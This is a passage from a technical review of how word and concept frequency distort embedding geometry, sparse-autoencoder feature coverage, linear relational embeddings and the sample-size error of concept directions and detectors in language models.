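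The result also held for measures that don't use a sphere. In a sample of 10,000 words, log frequency correlated at 0.60 with the average distance between a word's vectors and at 0.58 with the largest distance. The correlation with the vectors' average length was even stronger, at 0.68. This complicates the explanation because some of the extra radius may have no effect on cosine. Making every vector in a cloud 10% longer also makes the radius 10% larger but leaves every cosine the same. Across the WiC pairs, the radius explained 17% of the variation in cosine.

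Polysemy, having several senses, could also explain why common words have wide clouds. Common words have many senses, and more senses should widen a word's cloud. Among 1,253 words from WiC, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, about 13 are explained only by frequency and about 10 only by the number of senses. The remaining 35 could be due to either.

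Counting senses is also a crude control, because a common word with a single dictionary sense may still appear in more varied sentences than a rare one. The 2021 paper controlled for this using country names. In ordinary Wikipedia sentences, the spheres for the names of African countries had radii 15% smaller, on average, than those for North American ones. When Zhou and colleagues put every name into the same sentences, such as one about wanting to visit the country and try its food, the gap was still 13%. More varied test sentences therefore cannot explain most of the gap, though more varied *training* sentences could.

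These differences in spread went with differences in cosine similarity. The name "United States" had a cosine of 0.7 or more with only one other country's name, while "Venezuela" reached that level with more than 50. Part of this difference may come from how often each name appears in English text, so it does not necessarily mean that BERT represents Venezuela as a typical country and the United States as a unique one. The evidence that frequency is the cause is indirect, because the paper correlates the radii with each country's gross domestic product (r = 0.36), and wealthier countries differ from poorer ones in more than how often people write about them. The same pattern appeared in a version of BERT trained on additional data, from Wikipedia in 104 more languages.

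In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues placed 500 words in the same 30 sentences and trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's vector. The classifier was wrong in 4.5% of cases for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in BERT's training data and in less than 0.07% for words with more than 100,000. BERT's vectors for common words thus contain more information about the surrounding sentence, which may explain why they take up more space.

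Compact clouds inflate cosine similarities between rare words, but they can also make those words easier for a classifier to identify. In the same paper, "identity probes" were logistic regressions that had to pick which of 1,000 words an activation vector came from, after training on one example of each word. They failed on 40% of examples for words that occurred over 10 million times in the language model's training data, but on only 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times. This is expected with one training example per word, because a single point represents a compact cloud better than a wide one.

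### How a wide cloud lowers cosine

Zhou and colleagues use the two-dimensional case, where the sphere is a circle, to argue why a larger sphere would lead cosine to understate similarity. A circle with radius r and its centre at distance c from the origin covers an angle of 2 × arcsin(r/c) as seen from the origin. Suppose another word's vector w points along the circle's edge, and people call two words similar when their cosine is at least 0.98, an angle of at most 11.5°.

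- With c = 10 and r = 1, the circle covers 11.5°, so every point in it counts as similar to w.
- With c = 10 and r = 2, the circle covers 23.1°. If the points lie symmetrically around the centre, just under half count as similar.

The argument assumes that w moves outwards as the circle grows, so that it stays on the edge, and that the points keep the same arrangement inside the circle. If w instead stays 20° away from the centre, no point in the smaller circle counts as similar but some in the larger one do, so a wider cloud raises the similarity. In general, a wider cloud with the same centre allows a wider range of cosines. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the argument does not explain why a common word has a low similarity to itself across sentences.

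A formula from Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, helps to fill that gap, and it works in any number of dimensions. For the contextual cloud of one vocabulary item, let Q be the average squared length of the vectors, M the squared length of their mean, and V their total variance, summed over all coordinates. Then:

Q = M + V

If all the vectors have roughly the same length, the average cosine between two independently chosen occurrences is about M/Q, or 1 − V/Q. So when Q is fixed, a larger variance V lowers the word's similarity to itself.

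In BERT's sixth layer, V rises and M falls as token frequency increases, while Q hardly changes. For instance, "once" occurred 5,022 times in Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's sample and "winked" 229 times. Their values of Q are nearly equal, at 494 and 486, but V is 254 for "once" and 81 for "winked". The formula gives an average cosine of about 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked".

Frequency is far from the only influence on V. "His" occurred 94,718 times and has a variance of 167, while "jewel" occurred 157 times and has a variance of 208. This difference is the opposite of the general trend.

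### Evidence from decoder models

BERT is an encoder, which reads the text on both sides of a word, while today's chatbots are decoders, which read only the text before it. There is little evidence that frequency widens contextual clouds in decoders. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira tested the effect directly on about 12 million activation vectors from each of six models (two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). Variance rose with frequency in all six models, generally in every layer. But only the GPT-2 models are decoders, and the larger one has just 345 million parameters. The researchers call for tests on larger models.

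GPT-2 also differed from the encoders in where it normalises vectors, which affects cosine. BERT and RoBERTa normalise each vector at the end of every layer, which keeps Q nearly constant, so in their middle layers an increase of 1 in M went with a decrease of about 1 in V. GPT-2 normalises vectors before each block, so the length of the running total can vary. Even in the GPT-2 layer with the strongest relationship, an increase of 1 in M went with a decrease of only about 0.2 in V. Common words in GPT-2 can therefore have both a larger variance and longer vectors, and the two changes partly cancel in the ratio V/Q. Later decoders such as Qwen2.5 also normalise before each block, so BERT's figures for cosine may not apply to them even if the trend in variance does.

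Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 decoders with up to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others, in which they asked the model to think of, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in what direction each change of prompt moved the word's vector. In the four models for which they report correlations, abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. Words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec moved less, relative to their vectors' length, than words with few.

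These results show that in large decoders, too, the effect of context on a word depends on the word's meaning. Frequency's contribution is still unclear, because Hu and colleagues relate the movements to concreteness and neighbourhood density, not to frequency, and both properties may vary with frequency. A regression like Zhou and colleagues', with frequency, concreteness and number of senses as competing explanations, would be a more informative test.

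*Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (Lotz, Salesky and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing frequency as a cause. It compares two versions of PIXEL, an encoder that takes images of text, cut into small squares, as input. In the original version, the same word can fall across the squares in many ways, so the model seldom receives exactly the same input twice. The new version always draws a word as the same series of two-letter squares, so common words produce frequently repeated inputs. Lotz and colleagues compared the 100 most common words with 100 rare words that each occurred about 1,000 times. In the original model, the vectors of common words were more alike than those of rare words. In the new version they were less alike, as in BERT. The pattern changed when the frequency of identical inputs changed, although the new way of drawing words may have affected training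 in other ways.

### Two kinds of spread with opposite trends

Bernas and colleagues appear to contradict all this. Their account of anisotropy assumes that frequent words stay close to their usual positions, and they found that frequent tokens are *more* tightly confined than rare ones. In four Pythia and two SmolLM2 models, all decoders, log frequency correlated at about −0.5 with a token's average distance from its centre.

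The two results concern different sets of vectors. Zhou and colleagues held the trained model fixed and varied the sentence. Bernas and colleagues used no sentences in their measurement; they recorded a token's row in the embedding matrix at many points in training and measured how far it moved. Before the first layer of a trained Pythia model, every occurrence of "the" has the same vector, however much its row moved during training.

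Both trends make sense. Training updates the row for "the" constantly, so it settles early and then moves little, though the layers can still add very different vectors to it in different sentences. The row for a rare token gets few updates and may still be moving toward its final position. Bernas and colleagues left out the earliest checkpoints to avoid counting such movement, but a slow drift could continue long afterwards and would count as spread.

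| What varies | What stays fixed | As frequency rises, spread | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence around a word | The trained model | Rises | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 |
| The training checkpoint | The vocabulary item | Falls | Pythia, SmolLM2 |

The second trend may not hold for all models. In EuroBERT, an encoder, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the balance of languages in EuroBERT's training data may have weakened the effect.

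Because of this distinction, their explanation of anisotropy also has a gap. It concerns the activation vectors that enter a layer, but their measurement supports its assumption about frequent words only for the embedding matrix. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's results suggest the opposite for the contextual vectors that later layers receive, at least in the models they tested.

The effect of rarity on cosine similarity can also reverse in the embedding matrix. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) examines a GPT model whose vocabulary contains duplicates, pairs of items that are copies of the same word fragment. Because the copies have the same meaning, their embeddings should be very similar. Their similarity depended mainly on how often the rarer copy occurred, and the cosine was lower when that copy was rare. Rarity therefore makes cosine understate similarity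 in this model's embeddings, whereas it makes cosine overstate similarity in BERT's contextual vectors.

A concept's cloud adds one more source of spread, because its examples usually contain different words. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split the variance of a pooled set of vectors into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each word + variance between the words' means

The within-word and between-word parts of the variance both weight each word by how often it occurs in the set. Suppose people always express one concept with a single technical term, whose vectors have a variance of 100. They express another with ten equally common words, each also with a variance of 100, whose means lie at an average squared distance of 50 from their shared centre. The second concept's total variance is 100 + 50 = 150. The first concept looks more compact because people use only one word for it,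 even though every word has the same variance.

### Volume magnifies small differences

Researchers who want to know how much room a concept takes up sometimes go from radius to volume. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is a constant times rⁿ, so making the radius 1% larger multiplies the volume by 1.01ⁿ. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and

1.01⁷⁶⁸ = e^(768 × ln 1.01) ≈ e^7.64 ≈ 2,084.

In 4,096 dimensions, a 1% increase in radius multiplies the volume by about 5 × 10¹⁷. Any small bias in the radius, whether from token frequency or the choice of sentences, therefore causes an enormous difference in volume.

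Zhou and colleagues' figure of 2,084 is correct for a ball that extends in all 768 dimensions. But they had ten vectors per word, and ten points can span at most nine dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. Within those nine dimensions, a 1% larger radius multiplies the volume by 1.01⁹, an increase of about 9%. We cannot tell from ten sentences how far the cloud extends in the other 759 dimensions, so it is safer to compare the radii.

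### How the number of examples changes the answer

Rare concepts usually have fewer examples, and most measures of size and dimension depend on the number of examples. In the table, n is the number of examples, d is the number of coordinates, and λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

| Measure | Definition | Effect of more examples from the same distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
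| Average pairwise distance | Mean Euclidean distance over all pairs of examples | Less noise, but the same value on average |
| Bounding radius | Radius of the smallest sphere around the examples | Grows or stays the same |
| Log-determinant | ln λ₁ + … + ln λ_d | Minus infinity until n exceeds d, then typically rises towards the true value |
| Participation ratio | (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) | Typically rises towards the true value |

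**Average pairwise distance** is the safest of the four. Each pair of independent examples gives an unbiased estimate of the mean distance, so an estimate from ten examples is noisy but correct on average. But fifty prompts written from one template aren't independent. They will lie closer together than fifty unrelated prompts, and their average distance will mostly reflect the template.

Total variance is almost as safe, but dividing by n instead of n − 1 multiplies the expected estimate by (n − 1)/n, which makes it 10% too small for ten examples. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira divide by n, which in their study is the word's frequency in the sample, so part of the rise in variance with frequency is an artefact. That part is small, because they fitted their trends only to items with at least ten occurrences, which limits the bias to 10%, while the variance of "once" is three times that of "winked".

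**The bounding radius** never shrinks as examples are added, since a sphere around fifty points also contains any ten of them. For isotropic normal data in high dimensions, the points are all nearly the same distance apart, and the radius is roughly proportional to √((n − 1)/n). Going from 10 examples to 50 therefore makes the radius about 4% larger. In 768 dimensions, that multiplies the volume by roughly 10¹⁴, even though the distribution has not changed. Zhou and colleagues avoided this bias by using ten sentences for every word.

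**The log-determinant** is twice the logarithm of the usual volume estimate, which is the product of the square roots of the eigenvalues. It fails completely when examples are scarce. After centring, 50 examples span at most 49 dimensions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions at least 4,047 eigenvalues are exactly zero. The estimated volume is then zero, and the log-determinant is minus infinity.

A common fix is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue, but the constant largely determines the result. With 50 examples, changing it from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the log-determinant by more than 9,300, nearly all of it from directions in which the examples contain no information. More examples also make the concept appear larger. For isotropic data with a variance of 1 in each direction, the true log-determinant is 0. With a constant of 0.001, the estimate is about −27,740 from 50 examples and −27,240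 from 100.

Having more examples than dimensions removes the zero eigenvalues but not the bias. With 8,192 examples of the same isotropic data, twice the number of dimensions, the log-determinant is still near −1,260. Sampling makes some eigenvalues too large and others too small, and the small ones lower the sum of the logarithms more than the large ones raise it. For normally distributed data, this bias doesn't depend on the true covariance matrix, so it cancels in a comparison between two concepts with the same number of examples, but not if one has 8,192 and the other 80,000.

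**The participation ratio** is k in the IsoScore formula. It equals d for isotropic data and 1.25²/1.0625, or about 1.5, for the ellipse with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25.

Its bias follows from what sampling does to the two sums in the definition. Take n independent examples of isotropic data with variance 1. The estimated eigenvalues still add up to about d. But they are unequal by chance, which raises the sum of their squares from d to about d + d²/n. The participation ratio is therefore about

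d² / (d + d²/n) = nd / (n + d).

In 4,096 dimensions, where the true value is 4,096, this gives:

| Number of examples | Estimated participation ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 49 |
| 500 | 446 |
| 5,000 | 2,252 |
| 50,000 | 3,786 |

With 50 examples, the estimated participation ratio depends almost entirely on the number of examples. A similar formula holds approximately for anisotropic data if d stands for the true participation ratio. A true value of 1,000 would then give an estimate of about 48, and a true value of 4,096 would give about 49, a difference too small to detect in practice. A low dimension is still detectable, since a cloud with a true participation ratio of 5 gives about 4.5. An estimate far below the number of examples is therefore informative, but one close to that number indicates only that the true value is much larger than the number of examples.

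Like the participation ratio, the entropy-based effective rank cannot exceed n − 1 when it is computed from n centred examples. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, scale the eigenvalues to proportions pᵢ that sum to 1 and compute exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). For the ellipse this gives 1.65, slightly more than the participation ratio, because the effective rank gives more weight to small eigenvalues. Li and colleagues used 15,000 text sequences, far more than most studies of a single concept could collect.

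The effective rank of activations in the OLMo and Pythia decoders first collapsed during training, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, all three phases appeared only when some classes were much more frequent than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions. If a concept's cloud of activations shrinks between two checkpoints, the shrinkage may therefore reflect a change in the whole activation space.

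The biases in size and dimension mostly make a rare concept look smaller and lower-dimensional. If its words are rare, their contextual embeddings probably form narrower clouds than those of common words, at least in models like BERT. If the analyst also has fewer examples, the bounding radius, the log-determinant and the participation ratio all tend to come out lower still. With 50 examples of a rare concept and 5,000 of a common one, the formula for isotropic data predicts dimension estimates of 49 and 2,252, even if the two concepts have the same distribution.

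## Rare concepts and small samples

A detector for a rare concept can fail for two reasons. The model may not have learned in training to represent the concept as a direction, in which case more labelled examples won't help. Or the model may have a usable direction, but the analyst has too few examples to find it.

### Linear relations form for common facts

The most direct evidence on the first problem is the link between linear representations of facts and how often the terms in those facts appear together in text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) measured this link for relations between a subject and an object, such as "plays the instrument", which relates Miles Davis to the trumpet.

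For each relation they fitted a linear relational embedding (LRE). Let s be the subject's activation vector in a middle layer and o the final vector from which the model predicts the object. The model gets from s to o through many nonlinear steps, which the LRE replaces with one linear formula:

o ≈ βWs + b

To find the matrix W, the researchers ran the model on eight examples of the relation, each after a few solved examples in the prompt. For each of the eight, they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each coordinate of s changes each coordinate of o. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of what remains after subtracting each Jacobian times s from o. The average Jacobian underestimates the slope, and the number β corrects for this. Eight examples provide a lot of data, because each Jacobian contains about 17 million numbers in a model with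 4,096 coordinates. The researchers used eight examples for every relation, so differences between relations can't come from sample size.

The main test used the LRE to edit a subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's object, for example "guitar" for Miles Davis. The causality score is the proportion of these edits that worked. Merullo and colleagues preferred it to checking whether the LRE and the model predict the same token, because a barely trained model that keeps predicting one token can pass that check.

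They then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. For two OLMo models, whose training data are public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms and repeated the comparison at eight points in training. For GPT-J, they used counts from the whole dataset.

Across 24 relations, the average number of subject-object co-occurrences correlated with causality at r = 0.82. The frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59) correlated less strongly. Causality averaged above 0.9 once a relation's pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training the model reached that count.

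Linear forms also appeared for some relations below these thresholds, so Merullo and colleagues go too far in concluding that frequencies below the threshold will not yield LREs. Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. Nobody retrained a model with more or fewer mentions of the same facts, so something else about common facts could explain the linear forms.

Causality may track co-occurrence because models answer questions about common facts better. It does correlate with accuracy, though slightly less than with co-occurrence (0.74 against 0.82 in OLMo-7B). But accuracy can be high when causality is low. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times per pair on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, with a causality score of 44%. So a model can have knowledge that a single linear map fails to capture, and an analyst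 who finds no linear form shouldn't conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

It is also unclear how to apply a count of word pairs to other kinds of concept. The correlation with frequency fell to 0.42 on eight commonsense relations. Merullo and colleagues point out that counting co-occurrences of "researching history" and "historian" misses many passages from which a model could learn what a historian is. Deception has no obvious pair to count. On this evidence, I would not expect a deception direction to appear at the thousandth example, or at any other particular number.

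### Estimating frequency without the training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so analysts often cannot count how many times a concept appeared in it. Merullo and colleagues tried to infer the counts from the LREs. Using one model, whose counts they knew, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a term's frequency from measures of how well the LRE worked for it. They then applied the forest to the other model, after adjusting for the amount of training text. They considered a prediction correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

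| Quantity predicted | Tested on | Using LRE measures | Using the model's accuracy and probabilities | Always guessing the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object frequency | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object frequency | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method works best for the frequency of single objects in GPT-J. When tested on OLMo, it barely beats guessing the average for co-occurrence, the quantity most closely tied to linearity. Individual errors can be very large. The method estimated the frequency of the constellation Boötes as 974,550 from the star Arcturus, when the true count was 2,817. It estimated the frequency of "Princess Diana" as 5,826 from Prince William and 131 from Prince Harry, when the true count was 27,094. An auditor could use such estimates to sort many terms roughly by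 frequency, but not to certify that a particular concept is common enough.

### Why sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts

An SAE can lack a feature for a concept that the model represents well, because the SAE's training objective averages over tokens.

Suppose a concept appears in a proportion p of tokens and each time adds a vector of length a, perpendicular to everything else in the activation. If the SAE has no feature for it, the squared error grows by a² each time the concept appears. If the SAE has a feature with coefficient f, the cost is (a − f)² + λf, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The cost is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Subtracting that minimum from a² gives the saving per appearance, and multiplying by p gives the saving in the average loss:

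p(a − λ/2)²

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained on a loss averaged over tokens, so a feature for a concept that appears once in a thousand tokens reduces the loss a million times as much as a feature for an equally strong concept that appears once in a billion. When the number of features is limited, training favours the common concept. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest coefficients for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty, but they also average the error over tokens, so frequency matters just as much.

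Rarity also weakens the pressure to keep a feature separate from others. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, split the average squared length of an SAE's reconstructions into a term for each feature and a term for each pair. A pair's term is the product of three numbers: the cosine between the two directions, how often both features are active, and the average product of their coefficients when they are. If one feature is rare, the two are seldom active together, so even a large cosine with a common feature changes the average very little.

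Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how a concept's frequency affects whether an SAE has a feature for it. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept's feature, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. Claude described what activated each feature, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept.

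Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. In every category, whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. The frequency at which an SAE had a 50% chance of having a feature for a concept was slightly below 1 divided by the SAE's number of live features (those that activated at least once in 10 million tokens).

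| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Live features | 1 divided by live features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the number of training tokens also has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of tokens, so finding concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much.

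The threshold for linear relations in OLMo-7B, 1,000 co-occurrences in 2 trillion tokens, is one in 2 billion, far below the 1 in 12 million at which the largest SAE began to miss concepts. The comparison is loose because it is between pairs of words in one model and single words in another. Still, it suggests that a model can form linear structure for things much too rare to get their own SAE feature.

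An SAE can retain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could specify with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Even when a concept does have its own feature, that feature can stay inactive in some of the places where the concept appears. Searching the list of features for a concept's name is therefore a poor way to tell whether the model represents it.

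### Training a sparse autoencoder on the right text

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on data much like the model's own, so they could not tell whether the model's training data or the SAE's made the difference. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) changed only the SAE's data. They made specialised SAEs by taking an ordinary SAE and training it further on text about one subject.

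For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched a large web corpus for similar passages, collecting 13.9 million tokens. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens worsened performance on the new format, probably because the SAE learned the papers' style.

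Coverage was measured by multiplying each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and recording the ten vocabulary items with the highest scores. The specialised SAE covered considerably more of the rare items in physics text than an SAE trained further on general text. Since the language model was the same, the SAEs' training data must account for part of the gap. But this test counts vocabulary items, so it gives better evidence about token frequency than about concept frequency.

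Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss combines tokens. In place of the average of the losses L₁ to L_N, they used a tilted loss:

(1/t) ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

As t approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Take 99 tokens with a loss of 1 and one badly reconstructed token with a loss of 5:

| t | Combined loss | Weight of the badly reconstructed token in training |
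| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 10 | 4.54 | Nearly 100% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, a very large t reduced the worst errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. The features also became broader, which makes them better for detecting concepts but less precise for controlling them. A weakness of the method is that rarity is not the only cause of high loss. Garbled text can also cause it, and so could the massive activations at the first token, so it would be better to exclude those activations before using a tilted loss.

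For the practical test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers then removed SAE features related to gender and measured accuracy on the group with the most errors, such as male nurses. In a second version of the test, they first cut each SAE to an eighth of its size, to imitate one that lacks important features.

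| SAE used | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The headline gain falls from 12.5 points to half a point after retraining. The gain for the cut-down SAE remains, but further training on any text might have repaired some of the damage, and the comparison doesn't include a cut-down SAE trained for equally long on unselected text. Gender is also not a rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues still want to test the method on AI safety, where the need for starting examples could be a serious obstacle because the search can only find text that resembles what the analyst already has.

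### Do rare features recur across training runs?

If an SAE produces a feature for a rare concept, another training run may not produce the same feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features between each pair of SAEs and counted a match as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. In a smaller model, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of eight other SAEs.

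The features that no other run shared tended to be those that activated least often, but many of them were more active than features found in every run. Some unshared features also had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss an interpretable feature.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. Features that recurred in at most 5% of runs were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those in at least 95%. The unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

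Yet the unstable features, as a group, occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did, and this region was similar from run to run, so the features were not just noise. Different runs seem to divide the same region along different axes. For a rare concept, checking whether a group of features recurs may therefore be safer than relying on one feature and its label.

Activation frequency by itself is a weak predictor of whether an SAE feature will recur across runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted recurrence from measurements of a single run alone in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Activation frequency gave an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. A feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours gave 0.82, and six measurements together gave 0.87. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than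 isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

Neither result is much evidence about very rare concepts. An activity of 0.18% is about one token in 560. Lim and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, a cutoff of about one token in 13,000. A concept at the 1-in-12-million threshold of the largest Claude SAE would be nearly a thousand times rarer than that cutoff.

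More features also recur between runs when SAEs are trained for longer. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a similar rise, using a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9. About 20% of features matched between runs after training on 200 million activation vectors, but fewer than 0.4% did when the SAEs trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288. A feature that is active once in a million tokens is active about 50 times in 50 million, so its failure to recur could mean that training was too short. Comparing rare and common features after the same number of activations would help to test this explanation.

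Combining several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovers more features than training one. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) either pool the features of SAEs with different starting weights or train each new SAE on the errors left by the previous ones. Both approaches can outperform a single SAE with the same total number of features. But each SAE still minimises an average over tokens, so rare concepts remain at a disadvantage.

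### The error of a difference of means

Now suppose that the model does have a good direction for the concept. How many examples does the analyst need to find it?

Let μ₊ be the true mean of activation vectors with the concept, μ₋ the true mean without it, and d = μ₊ − μ₋ the true concept direction. The analyst estimates d from n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples. Assume that the examples are independent and that both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. The average of n examples then has covariance Σ/n around the true mean. The errors of the two averages are independent, so their covariances add:

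covariance of the error = Σ(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

The expected squared length of the error is the sum of its variances over all coordinates. Writing tr(Σ) for the total variance of the activations, this is

expected squared error = tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

The variance of the error along any direction is proportional to the variance of the activations along that direction. If a rogue dimension holds half the total variance, it also accounts for half the expected squared error, whether or not it is related to the concept.

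In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the error is perpendicular to d. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is therefore roughly

cosine ≈ √[ |d|² / (|d|² + expected squared error) ]

Suppose the total variance is 1,000, half of it in one rogue direction, and the squared concept length |d|² is 20. The concept has no component in the rogue direction, and there are so many negatives that 1/n₋ is negligible. With 20 positives, the expected squared error is 1,000/20 = 50, and the estimate's cosine with the true direction is √(20/70) = 0.53. Removing the rogue direction halves the error to 25 and raises the cosine to √(20/45) = 0.67.

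| Positive examples | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine after removing the rogue direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An analyst who compared a concept that has 2,000 examples to one that has 20 might conclude that the model represents the rarer concept poorly, although the two are equally strong. The figures for small samples are also approximate, because much of the error lies in a single direction and varies from sample to sample. If the errors are normally distributed, about 5% of 20-example samples will give a cosine below 0.38.

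Small samples also make the estimated direction too long. Its expected squared length is the true squared length of 20 plus the expected squared error, for a total of 70 with 20 positive examples and 20.5 with 2,000. A rare concept can therefore appear to affect the activations more than a common one. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) observed this pattern in experiments on steering, which means adding a concept direction to a model's activations to change its output. With more examples, the raw difference between the averages shrank while steering improved.

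Extra negatives help only up to a point. With 20 examples of each kind, the expected squared error is 100 and the cosine is 0.41. Unlimited negatives would raise the cosine only to 0.53. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse the common situation in which concept examples are scarce and random ones are plentiful. They prove that, for several ways of fitting a direction, the variance due to the choice of random examples falls in inverse proportion to their number. But they hold the concept examples fixed. An analyst who reuses the same 20 positives with more and more negatives will get almost the same direction every time, but that direction can still be wrong.

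### How the examples relate to each other

The formula assumes independent examples, but researchers often write prompts in pairs that differ only in the concept. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other then cancels much of the variation they share. If the members correlate at 0.9 in every coordinate, 20 pairs give an expected squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.9) × 1,000/20 = 10. The cosine is 0.82, compared with 0.41 for 20 unrelated examples of each kind. Careful pairing can therefore help more than a large increase in sample size. However, pairing does not remove a difference that all the pairs share, such as a rarer word in every positive prompt.

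Similar positives have the opposite effect. If n examples have an average correlation of r with each other, their mean is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent examples. With r = 0.2, twenty prompts from one template are worth about four independent ones, and 2,000 are worth about five. In the example above, five independent positives give a cosine of 0.30. Generating thousands of variations on one prompt is therefore no substitute for a few dozen examples that are really different.

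A rare word can need fewer examples than a common one for an accurate estimate of its mean embedding, because its embeddings can vary less across contexts. In BERT's sixth layer, "winked" had about a third of the variance of the more common "once", so estimating its mean to the same squared error would take only about a third as many examples. The same low variance makes cosine similarity misleading. The advantage in sample size shrinks if the concept's examples use many different words, since the variance between the words then adds to the error.

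### From direction to detector

A cosine close to 1 doesn't guarantee a good detector. An error along the rogue direction is likely to be large, and it distorts the scores of new text because activations vary widely along that direction.

Suppose the other half of the variance in this example is spread evenly over 500 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and that scores are normally distributed. The true direction would separate the two groups with an AUROC above 0.99. A direction estimated from 20 positives separates the groups' average scores by about 20. But the estimate has an expected squared error of 25 in the rogue direction, where the variance is 500, so this error adds 25 × 500 = 12,500 to the variance of the scores. Everything else adds 45. The standard deviation is therefore about 112, and the AUROC is 0.55, little better than chance.

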